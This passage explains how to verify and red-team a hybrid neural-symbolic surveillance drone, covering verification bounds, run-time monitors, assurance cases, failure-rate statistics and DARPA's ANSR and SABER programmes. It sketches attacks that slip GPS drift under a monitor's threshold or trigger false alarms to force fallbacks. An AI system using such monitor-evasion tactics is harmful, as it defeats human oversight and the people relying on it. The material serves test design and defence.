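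In the keep-out case, a certificate for the landmark network would not show that the network had recognised the right church tower. The red team should check whether the drone gives certified answers extra weight. If it does, an attacker has a reason to try to cause wrong answers that are still certified.

### What verification of hybrids now achieves

Verifying a hybrid means carrying the bounds on a network's outputs through the rules that use them. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, did this for a driving system with two networks. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the system obeys them is

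P = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front))

If the probabilities are 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, then P = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. An image counts as robust if P stays above 0.5 under every allowed disturbance.

Each disturbance gives a range for every probability in the formula. The extreme values of P occur when each probability is at one end of its range, so an exact method may have to check 2ⁿ combinations for n probabilities, or over a million for 20. Manginas and colleagues avoided this by treating the networks and rules as one calculation and passing ranges through every step. The bounds are valid but can be loose. In an invented example, braking has a probability of 0.6 to 0.9, accelerating 0.1 to 0.4, a red light 0.3 to 0.4 and a car in front 0.1 to 0.2. The method takes the lowest value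 of every term and gets a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648. If the probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to 1, the true minimum is 0.792.

In a test of hybrids that added handwritten digits, this looseness made little difference. For sums of five digits and ε = 0.001, the method verified 76.67% of the examples, compared with 78.31% for a method that handled the rules exactly. With ε = 0.01, the exact method could not verify any sum of five digits in 72 hours.

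The driving test used real dashcam images:

| Largest change to each pixel value | Images verified as robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The method took less than a tenth of a second per image, so speed was no obstacle, but the disturbances were tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a single brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004, and the method verified no images at a quarter of that. The network may still be robust on an unverified image, because the bounds are loose. The researchers expect networks trained to be easy to verify would allow substantially larger disturbances.

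The property is also weaker than it sounds, because the rules use the networks' own labels. If one network misses a red light and the other accelerates, the car drives through the light and the system still satisfies the rules. The proof therefore shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other, and the developers need separate evidence that the labels are right.

### Missed alarms and forced fallbacks

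A run-time monitor can compensate for gaps in a proof, but it also makes errors. It may fail to trigger when the drone is in danger (a *missed alarm*) or trigger when the drone is safe (a *false alarm*).

Suppose a monitor looks for GPS faults and triggers if the estimated position jumps by more than a set distance in one second. These invented figures show the usual trade-off:

| Jump that triggers the monitor | Dangerous faults missed | Safe missions interrupted |
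|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1% | 30% |
| 2 metres | 5% | 4% |
| 4 metres | 30% | 0.2% |

If a dangerous fault occurs in one mission in 1,000, the middle setting produces about 40 false alarms for every real one, so an operator used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

The figures in the table are for accidental faults, and an attacker can do much worse. An attacker can cause a missed alarm by shifting the position only 10 centimetres per second. None of the three settings detects this, and after 150 seconds, halfway through the mission, the error reaches the 15 metres that defeated the top claim earlier.

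An attacker who cannot make the drone crash or enter a zone can still end its mission by causing false alarms. Suppose the drone needs 240 of its 300 seconds for the search. When the monitor triggers, the drone hovers until it has received ten seconds of normal readings, then spends five seconds planning a new route. Four interruptions use up the 60 spare seconds, and a fifth makes the mission fail.

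The attacker hides eight weak transmitters along the route, each with an independent 60% chance of triggering the monitor once. The probability of at least five interruptions is

Σ C(8, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁸⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 8, which is about 59%

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the eight transmitters. If the chance of a false alarm at each place were an ordinary 5%, five interruptions would happen in only about one mission in 65,000. A test without an attacker would therefore almost certainly miss the problem.

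If the fallback is to land, a single alarm ends the mission, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9%. The attacker may also be able to choose where the drone lands and wait there to steal it. The drone never enters a keep-out zone in either version, so a score that counts only safety violations would be perfect.

Developers can reduce forced fallbacks by making the monitor less sensitive, but this increases missed alarms. The red team should therefore report missed alarms, false alarms and mission success under the same attack. To identify the false alarms, it can replay each alarm in the simulator with the monitor switched off. If the drone stays safe in the replay, the fallback was unnecessary.

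### Assurance 2.0 and the ArduCopter case

An assurance case for a real aircraft may contain hundreds of claims, written in ordinary language by different people. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed the Assurance 2.0 method in 2021 to make such cases easier to challenge. As Murugesan, Wong and colleagues explain in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), evidence in an Assurance 2.0 case supports claims, and arguments connect these claims to larger ones. Side claims state why an argument is valid, and defeaters record doubts about any part of the case.

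The method favours deductive arguments, in which the top claim must be true if everything below it is true. This makes missing conditions easier to find. The keep-out case, for instance, needs a side claim that nobody activates a zone around the drone. Once the developers have written this claim down, a reviewer can ask for evidence that it holds.

Assurance 2.0 also distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as the junction where the planned route crosses a zone. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as the simulator's perfect position data. A top claim is *indefeasibly justified* if the arguments and evidence support it and no unresolved defeater could change the decision.

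Murugesan and colleagues developed software that automatically checks parts of such a case, with funding from DARPA's Automated Rapid Certification of Software programme. They demonstrated it on ArduCopter, open-source software for drones. The top claim was that ArduCopter is fit for autonomous surveillance missions in its intended environment. To support this, the case had to show that ArduCopter meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous, meaning it has no unacceptable side effects.

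Each statement in the assurance case is entered as an object, a property and an environment. For the statement that the position error stays below 4 metres in open country, the object is "position estimate", the property is "error below 4 metres" and the environment is "open country". The software translates these entries into a logic program. A reasoning engine called s(CASP) then tries to derive the top claim and, if it fails, explains why. It also lists any unresolved defeaters.

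Experts write the rules for further checks. A consistency rule might forbid the case from stating both that a component has no vulnerabilities and that it has residual security risks. An adequacy rule lists the properties that the case must establish beneath a claim, so the engine can report, for example, that nobody has shown the software to be innocuous. A completeness rule for ArduCopter required every assessment to be finished, and the engine found that the case did not state that the security assessment was finished.

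In the keep-out case, such software could flag that the developers used an error bound from open country for a flight between tall buildings, provided they had recorded both environments. It could not detect that the true error was 15 metres, because it accepts the evidence without checking it. It also depends on the experts to think of the right rules.

Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases. A red team could run a stricter test by inserting, say, ten known flaws into a copy of a case and counting how many the software and the human reviewers find. If they find only six, they have probably missed some of the original flaws too.

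### A safety case that nobody seriously challenged

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Over the preceding years, its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the aircraft. The Nimrod Review, the 2009 report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had failed to expose a serious fire hazard in the aircraft's design. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. The independent adviser responsible for checking the work did not check it properly.

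Critics of assurance cases object that the format itself invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A developer who has to argue that the drone is safe will collect records of successful missions, and may dismiss an unexplained entry into a keep-out zone as a simulator fault.

The developers of Assurance 2.0 reply that people should actively search for defeaters, and write down counterclaims and whole counter-cases. For the drone, a counter-case would start from the claim that it *will* enter a keep-out zone and include the best evidence for that. The drone's developers would then have to answer it.

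This is a good reply if the people writing the counter-case want it to succeed. Developers who have to challenge their own work can list easy defeaters and answer them all, which will make the case look stronger. A red team has more reason to find the difficult ones. The number of resolved defeaters is therefore a poor measure of a case's quality unless reviewers also know who proposed the defeaters and how hard those people looked.

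### Scoring an assured region

The developers could respond to the attacks by limiting their claim to light winds. They could even make the claim almost impossible to refute by limiting it to windless days with no buildings nearby. DARPA anticipated this problem and asked ANSR's teams to make the assured region as large as possible relative to the *expected mission region*, the conditions that the mission's specifications imply.

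A red team can therefore score an assured region by the violations inside it and by how much of the mission lies outside it. Here are invented results for two developers whose drones flew the same 1,000 missions, drawn from the expected conditions:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Assured region | Wind below 3 metres per second | Wind below 8 metres per second |
| Missions inside the region | 300 | 900 |
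| Violations inside | 0 | 4 |
| Missions outside the region | 700 | 100 |
| Violations outside | 21 | 6 |

B's drone entered keep-out zones in fewer missions overall, 10 against 21. But B claimed that it would never do so in wind below 8 metres per second, and the four violations refute this. A's claim survives the test, although it covers only 30% of missions. The next section covers the statistical question of how much 300 missions without a violation can show. A buyer who needs a guarantee and can wait for calm weather may prefer A's drone, while one who has to fly in most weathers and can tolerate a few violations may prefer B's.

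If B's four violations all happened in winds above 6 metres per second, B could shrink the assured region to exclude those winds. The revised claim would need to be tested on new missions, because B would have chosen the new limit to fit the old ones.

Coverage should be weighted by how often each condition occurs. If winds can reach 20 metres per second, B's region covers 40% of the possible wind speeds but 90% of the missions. Random missions are suitable for measuring this coverage, whereas falsification is better for finding violations inside the region.

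The red team should also check the developers' estimate of the risk outside the region. If A had predicted violations in 1% of those missions, there should have been about 7 in 700. The actual 21 would suggest that the estimate was much too low.

Developers can also enlarge an assured region by weakening the requirement. This can be legitimate, and DARPA asked the teams to analyse the trade-off. If B changed the claim to "never goes more than 5 metres into a keep-out zone", its region might well grow but would no longer be comparable with A's.

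Finally, the drone has to detect when it leaves the assured region. If its wind estimate can be wrong by 1 metre per second, A's drone may continue a mission in wind of nearly 4 metres per second as though the guarantee still applied. An attacker may also be able to change the conditions. For example, if the region requires a genuine GPS signal, anyone with a suitable transmitter can put the drone outside it. The red team should therefore calculate coverage both for ordinary missions and for missions with the attacker from the threat model, because a region that covers 90% of the former may cover none of the latter.

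## What a red-team result shows about failure rates

One valid failure refutes a claim that something never happens, such as the claim that the drone never enters an active keep-out zone in wind below 8 metres per second. The red team must be able to replay the failure, confirm that the conditions fell within the claim, and rule out a fault in the simulator or the scoring.

An unsuccessful search proves much less than a successful one. If the red team looks for three weeks and finds no failure, it has shown only that its methods did not find one in that time. The researchers attacking the Go program KataGo might have called it robust if they had stopped when the passing rule defeated their first adversary, but their next adversary beat it. A report of an unsuccessful search should therefore state the methods used, the access the team had and the number of runs.

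Many claims are about a failure rate, such as fewer than one violation in 1,000 missions. One failure does not refute such a claim, because a system can meet that rate and still fail occasionally.

### Why a count of failures is not a rate

A search for failures deliberately picks bad scenarios, so it finds failures far more often than ordinary use would produce them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference on a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay standing. The robot typically fell once in 110,000 random episodes, but a guided search needed only 33 episodes to make it fall. Taking one in 33 as the robot's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of more than 3,000.

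Failure counts from real operation also don't give a failure rate unless we know how much operation produced them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes raw event counts from studies that divide them by exposure, such as miles driven. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the US road-safety institute IIHS could calculate a crash rate for only one company, Waymo. US companies must report crashes of their self-driving cars but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage.

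### What a run without failures shows

To estimate a rate, the red team has to draw missions at random from the conditions of ordinary use. Suppose each mission has the same unknown probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability that n missions all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

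A limit of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 missions without a violation, or 250 hours of five-minute flights.

Developer A in the previous section had no violations in 300 missions inside its assured region, which gives an upper limit of 1% on its violation rate there. Developer B had four violations in 900 missions, or 0.44%. A drone with B's rate would complete 300 missions without a violation about 26% of the time, so A's record does not show that its drone violates zones less often inside its region than B's does.

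A single violation raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The team would then need about 4,700 missions, with no further violations, to support the same limit of one in 1,000. If the developers repair the drone, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier missions tested a different system.

The missions must also be independent. Suppose the team flies 3,000 missions in ten neighbourhoods, and the street plan alone determines whether a mission causes a violation. The team then has only ten useful observations. If no violations occur in any of the ten, the upper limit on the share of neighbourhoods that cause violations is 26%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent missions would give.

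Published drone tests are often much smaller. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface* (2026) reports five runs per mission for its main group of language models and one run for the others. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The formula does not apply to runs that a red team chose in order to cause failures. Suppose the drone violates a zone whenever the zone becomes active during replanning, and that this happens in 1% of real missions. The team would almost certainly see a violation in 3,000 random missions. A search that varies only the wind will never activate a zone during replanning, so it will miss this failure however many runs it makes. The runs of a search also depend on each other, because each result influences the next choice. The team may learn little more from 500 slight variations of the same gust than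 from one.

When a good search finds no failures, that can still be stronger evidence than random missions without failures, because the drone has survived harder conditions. But the result doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate unless we know how the chosen scenarios relate to ordinary use.

### How many missions the 5% target needs

For a drone with NEUSIS's success rate of 61.8%, a relative degradation of 5% means a fall to 58.7%. The number of independent missions needed in each condition to detect that fall is approximately

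n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is

7.84 × (0.236 + 0.242) / 0.031² ≈ 3,900

The baseline and the varied condition together need 7,800 missions, or 650 hours of simulated flight. With only 100 missions in each condition, the team would miss a true loss of 14 percentage points about half the time.

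A developer who runs a small test and finds no significant difference has not shown that the drone meets the target. Showing that the loss is below 5% requires the whole confidence interval for the loss to lie below 3.1 percentage points. This again takes nearly 3,900 missions per condition if the true loss is zero, and about four times as many if it is half the permitted amount.

The team must also count each mission, rather than each vehicle, as one result. One example mission in *NEUSIS* has four target vehicles. The drone searches for all four in the same weather and with the same remaining time, so the four results are not independent.

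Matched scenarios can reduce the number of missions. The team flies each mission twice, with the same streets, parked cars and target, and changes only the weather, for instance. Some missions are easy in any weather and others are hard in any weather, and neither kind reveals anything about the loss. Only pairs with different outcomes do. If d is the share of such pairs, the team needs about

n = 7.84 × d / 0.031²

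pairs. With d = 10%, that is about 820 pairs, or 1,640 missions instead of 7,800. With d = 20%, the number doubles. If the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated, about 48% of the pairs differ and matching saves nothing. The team can estimate d from a small pilot test before it sets the final number.

Astu and colleagues used matched tasks to compare two versions of a system that writes drone programs. The version without their staged checks completed 11 of 20 navigation tasks, and the version with them completed 19. With the checks, nine tasks changed from failure to success and one from success to failure. If the two versions were equally good, ten changed results would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time. Matching did not make the comparison more precise here, because the outcome changed in half the tasks, but it revealed the task that got worse, which the totals would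 have hidden.

### Weighting the failures that a search finds

*Importance sampling* combines a search for failures with an estimate of their rate. The team tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in use, then gives each result a weight to correct for this:

weight = probability of the scenario in use / probability of the scenario in the test

Here are invented results from 1,000 missions:

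| Conditions | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Missions | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 200 | 0 |
| Windy | 9% | 30% | 0.3 | 300 | 6 |
| Windy and foggy | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 100 |

The raw violation rate is 10.6%. The weighted rate is (0 × 4.5 + 6 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.38%. If calm missions really never fail, a purely random test would need nearly seven times as many missions to estimate this rate equally well.

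A single violation in calm weather would have a weight of 4.5 and raise the estimate from 0.38% to 0.83%. With only 200 calm missions, the team might easily miss a failure that adds more to the estimate than all the others combined. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger in tests of language models, where the weights can become extremely large and the estimate can collapse if the test rarely samples a region where failures are fairly likely in use. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates also become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions, as they would for a drone that fails in fog and, for unrelated reasons, beside tall buildings.

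The share of missions assigned to each condition comes from a model of the drone's future missions. If that model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, however many missions the team flies. For example, if windy fog makes up 5% of missions instead of 1%, and calm weather makes up 86%, the true rate is 0.09 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.18%, three times the estimate. The team can reduce this problem by publishing the results for each condition, so that an operator on a foggy coast can apply local weights. Reweighting can't correct for a condition that the model leaves out, such as a zone that becomes active above the drone.

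### Learning where to look from weaker versions

Importance sampling is difficult because the team has to know roughly where the failures are before it has seen many of them. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used failures from earlier in training, because a half-trained robot falls often, and often for the same reasons as the finished one. They trained a neural network on those falls to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, and used its predictions to choose test episodes. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled each starting condition in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted failure probability. If two conditions were equally common, one with a 4% predicted risk was therefore sampled twice as often as one with a 1% risk.

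The experiments used the humanoid and a simulated racing car. The search figures below are medians for five trained controllers. To "estimate" a failure rate here means to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random episodes | Guided episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |
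| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the car's failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |

Estimating the humanoid's failure rate took hundreds of times as many guided episodes as finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every common way of failing. Random testing was even worse, needing more than 300,000 episodes, more than the robot's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid controller, random testing found no failures in 36, so it could not rank them.

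They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often found failures in fewer runs than random testing, but for one humanoid controller it found none, because the controller had learned to handle those cases without becoming safe in general. A red team that only repeats its old attacks on a retrained drone could be misled in the same way.

The method fails if the finished system has faults unlike those of its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure in some conditions, a limited test will often underestimate the failure rate. As a safeguard, they suggest running a random test in parallel and using its estimate if the random test finds at least several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. For the search drone, the red team would also need earlier versions or their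 training logs from the developers.

More recent work has kept the basic weighting and improved the choice of scenarios. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) finds the likely failure regions using a surrogate, a statistical approximation that takes less computation than the simulator. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees that hold for a limited number of samples. These guarantees cover sampling error but not errors in the model of the drone's missions.

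### Failures too rare to test for

Plain random testing becomes impractical as failures get rarer. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ to within about 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples. A system that fails on one mission in a million would therefore need about 100 million test missions.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test the reliability of aircraft and similar systems, which may be required to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a tester would wait ten billion hours on average to see one failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

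The two NASA researchers also rejected two apparent solutions. One is to repair faults as they are found, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate the curve. They did this for six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the curve held, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Developers can also estimate a system's failure rate by combining several components and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they will fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. But if both contain the same misunderstanding, they might fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers would think the system about a thousand times safer than it is. In an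 experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A hybrid's developers make the same mistake if they multiply the failure rates of a planner and a run-time monitor that use the same position estimate.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

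| What the test should show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the human one, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20% below the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 500 years |

The researchers concluded that developers could not prove before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Common failures are easier to measure. Driving 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a car has no more than 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

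Ten years later, commercial operation has supplied some of the missing miles. In September 2026, Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles, nearly the 275 million in the table. But the 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies, which Waymo does not claim. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. These are the company's own figures, and most of the miles come from carrying passengers after release. The independent IIHS study covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

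### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

The zero-failure bound ignores everything known before the first mission. A Bayesian analysis starts from a probability based on earlier evidence and updates it with the test results. Suppose a proof and a review of the design give the developers 90% confidence that the drone never enters a zone. In the remaining 10% of cases, they think it does so once in 1,000 missions. After n clean missions, the probability that the drone has the fault is

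0.1 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This falls to 5% after about 750 missions, a quarter of the 3,000 that the zero-failure bound requires. If the developers start with only 50% confidence, they need about 2,900 missions, so the earlier evidence barely reduces the number needed.

The saving also depends on how often they think a faulty drone would fail. If it would enter a zone once in 10,000 missions, 750 clean missions reduce the probability of a fault only from 10% to 9.3%. For the billion-mission targets of Butler and Finelli, practically all the confidence would have to come from the earlier evidence. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise argues that only fairly modest claims of software reliability are scientifically justifiable.

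A Bayesian analysis is still useful to a red team because it shows which assumption to attack. If the proof treats a route as a list of points and ignores the flight between them, the 90% was too high and the developers need a longer test. They should state their starting probabilities before testing, because otherwise they could choose whatever figure makes the existing number of missions sufficient.

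### Success against the attacker's effort

Unlike wind, an intelligent attacker trying to push the drone into a zone decides whether to attack, experiments, learns from failed attempts, and repeats whatever works. A decoy that fools the drone may never appear until somebody invents it, and may then appear on every flight. There is therefore no fixed probability for random tests to estimate, or fixed scenario frequency for importance sampling to use.

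What the red team can measure is how often an attack succeeds when a specified attacker has spent a specified amount of effort. Here are invented results for the car thief and the opponent with a copy of the detector:

| Working days spent | Thief hides the car | Opponent passes off a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 85% |

An operator who worries only about thieves needs only the first row, since the threat model assumes a thief has one evening. An operator who faces the better-equipped opponent learns that the drone can withstand a day of the attacker's work but not a month. Both still have to judge separately how likely an attack is.

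Effort can also be measured in queries, money or, as in the attacks on KataGo, computing power, and the team should report each measure that matters. If several teams attack and some give up, the report should include their results too, such as "no success in 20 days". Leaving them out would make the drone look easier to beat than it is.

The team must measure success on new missions, run after it has chosen its attack. If it tries 100 useless patterns in 20 missions each, and the drone misses the car 10% of the time anyway, there is a 68% chance that at least one pattern will seem to work in 30% or more of its missions. Repeating that pattern in 100 new missions would expose the mistake.

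The thief's results stop improving after five days. This may mean that no other car cover or parking place would work better, or that the team has run out of ideas. A new idea can quickly improve the results, so they describe only the attacks known when the test ended. The team should repeat the test when better attacks appear.

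## Independence, access and containment of the test

A report that a drone withstood 20 days of attack means little unless readers know who the attackers worked for, what they knew and what they were forbidden to try. If the developers paid the red team, picked its targets and could end any flight, the team may have spent those 20 days on attacks that everyone expected to fail. Giving the red team too much freedom is also risky, because an attack that spreads beyond the test can harm uninvolved people.

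### Who pays, chooses, stops and publishes

A red team can be independent of the developers in one respect and dependent on them in another.

| Question | What can go wrong in a test of the drone | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The team goes easy on a customer it hopes to work for again | The buyer pays a flat fee, whatever the result |
| Who chooses the targets and metrics? | The developers exclude the map because they know it is out of date | The team chooses, within a threat model agreed with the buyer |
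| Who can stop a test? | The developers end flights that are going badly | A safety officer decides, and a rule fixed beforehand says how to score stopped flights |
| Who may publish? | Only good results appear | The buyer commits to a public summary before the first flight |

Suppose a drone would succeed in 40 of 100 flights under attack. The developers' safety pilot ends 20 of the other 60 because the drone is "behaving oddly". If the team leaves those flights out, it reports a success rate of 50% instead of 40%. Somebody must be able to stop a flight, since a falling drone can injure people, but the team can count every stopped flight as a failure unless the cause lay outside the test, such as a walker on the range.

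Payment can also bias a team against the developers. If the buyer pays for each failure, the team has a reason to report one weakness as ten, for example by parking the same decoy on ten driveways and counting each as a separate failure.

### ANSR's evaluator

In ANSR, DARPA pays both the developers and the evaluator. Bidders could combine algorithm and assurance work in one proposal, but not development and evaluation. They also had to disclose conflicts of interest and explain how they would manage them. The evaluator therefore has little financial reason to please the developers. But its customer, DARPA, wants the programme to succeed, and the call provided for only one evaluation contract, so no second team checks the evaluator's work.

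Several parties share the choice of targets and metrics. DARPA set the initial metrics, the platform team writes the challenge problems, and the evaluator refines the metrics and identifies the baselines. DARPA said it might use the metrics to decide whether the developers' progress justified further funding.

The metrics need some refinement because a drone that rarely finds anything can meet the 5% degradation target. But an evaluator who changes a metric after seeing results can change the verdict. Suppose the drone reports the car's position to within 5 metres in 60 of 100 baseline missions and 54 of 100 varied ones, a loss of 10%. If the evaluator relaxes the limit to 10 metres, the counts might become 72 and 70, a loss of 2.8%, and the same flights would then meet the target. The change may be justified, for instance if operators only need to know which driveway the car is in. The evaluator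 should record when and why it changed the metric, and also report the result under the old one.

All ANSR contractors must cooperate closely and maintain what the standard agreement calls a "free and open information network". If one contractor doesn't deliver technical data to another on time, the second must tell DARPA's programme manager, and the government decides what to do. This helps the red team because a developer cannot simply withhold the planner's settings.

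The same duty could work against the red team if developers ask how it plans to test them. The agreement protects proprietary information but has no explicit exception for unseen test scenarios. Developers and evaluators also attend programme-wide meetings, two in the first phase and one in each later phase. It would be sensible to share the scoring rules and software interfaces early, and to keep the held-out neighbourhoods and the attacks secret until the scored runs.

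DARPA lets researchers publish basic research freely, but it expected some ANSR awards to require its permission to publish, because results could reveal how well military systems perform. A list of tricks that defeat a surveillance drone would be an obvious thing to restrict. As of October 2026, no red-team results from ANSR appear to be public. Outsiders can read the developers' own reports on NEUSIS and similar systems, but not the evaluator's findings.

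DARPA could keep the attack methods secret and still publish what access the evaluator had, how many attacks it tried and how often each class of attack succeeded. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether DARPA withheld a result because it was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

### How much the red team should know

A red team with inside knowledge usually finds more failures for the same effort. In an earlier example, the drone ignored any "car" longer than 6 metres, so a thief could hide the car by parking a trailer against its bumper. A red team that can read the rules may notice this within minutes. If a team can only watch flights, and a trailer happens to stand that close to the target in one mission in 500, the team will wait 500 missions on average, or about 42 hours of flying, to see the failure, and may still not work out why the drone missed the car.

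The advantage is not always so large. In RAND's experiment on a small image classifier, secrecy gave little protection, because uninformed attackers could train a substitute network on similar pictures. Such attackers would find it harder to guess a hand-written rule.

"Full access" to a hybrid system can mean different things. A team with the detector's parameters but not the rules will find different faults from a team with the rules but not the map or the priors. The test report should therefore list separately which of these the team had, along with any logs it could read and the number of queries it could make.

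How much the red team knows about the system also affects what its results show. If a team with no inside knowledge defeats the drone, the developers cannot object that real attackers know less. If that team fails, the result is weaker evidence of robustness than a fully informed team's failure, because an opponent who captures a drone and copies its software might still succeed. If a fully informed team succeeds, the developers can fairly ask whether any opponent could learn as much.

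A red team can test a system against both poorly informed and better informed attackers if it starts with little information and receives more later. The reverse order doesn't work, because people who have read the rules cannot forget them. However, the later attacks benefit from practice as well as from information. To separate the two effects, the buyer could give different levels of access to separate teams with equal skills and time.

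DARPA has made access a research question in its newer programme, SABER, which is building a red team for military AI. In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA objects that earlier research often gave attackers the model's parameters and perfect control of its inputs. DARPA treats the results as an upper bound on what such attacks can do, and considers it an open question whether attacks in the field reach that bound. The call therefore rules out giving the red team database passwords, ready-made backdoors in the sensors or model parameters in advance.

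Less than three weeks later, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) described a more flexible plan. The experiments would compare white-box (open-box), grey-box (partial), black-box (closed-box) and "hidden-box" access. Hidden-box presumably means that the attacker cannot even query the model. If the red team gets equal time at each level, the comparison could show how much secrecy protects a real vehicle.

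### Cooperative and adversarial phases

The Pentagon's cyber testing alternates between cooperative and adversarial tests. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides by the programme's manager (Bastian, 2025), shows six phases from a 2020 Pentagon guidebook. The first two phases are preparatory. Testers then look for vulnerabilities cooperatively and follow with an adversarial test, first while the system is in development and again when it is ready for operational use.

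In a cooperative phase of testing the search drone, the developers would explain how the drone corrects its GPS position, hand over logs and watch while the red team feeds it false signals. The developers could repair a fault the same afternoon. In the adversarial phase, the red team would act as the opponent in the threat model, and the drone's operators would not know when or how the team would attack.

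The cooperative phase comes first because adversarial testing is expensive, and engineers can point out simple flaws, such as a default password, before the red team uses time on a test range to find them. But testers who took part in the cooperative phase know things that an outside attacker would not. The red team can bring in new people for the adversarial phase, or state in its report that the attackers had inside knowledge.

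SABER's aim is to provide the phases that were still missing for AI security in 2025.

The National Academies also recommend a close relationship between red teams and ordinary testers, so that once a red team has discovered a threat, the testers can check for it routinely. Another office may make the final judgement. The National Academies quote Pentagon directive 3000.09, of January 2023, under which the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation evaluates whether autonomous weapons under that office's oversight have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". An armed version of the search drone could fall under this rule. The quoted passage specifies who judges the testing but gives no method for red-teaming a neural network or a planner.

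### SABER's exercises and their score

SABER is a 24-month programme with two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a driverless ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments, each a week long. The red team may combine printed patterns, adversarial examples, computer break-ins and interference with sensors.

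Companies develop the attack tools. A government team uses them and may draw on national laboratories and university research centres. Existing research projects lend their vehicles and drones but don't choose the attacks. In the FAQ, DARPA rules out any back-and-forth between the attackers and the system's owners during the tests.

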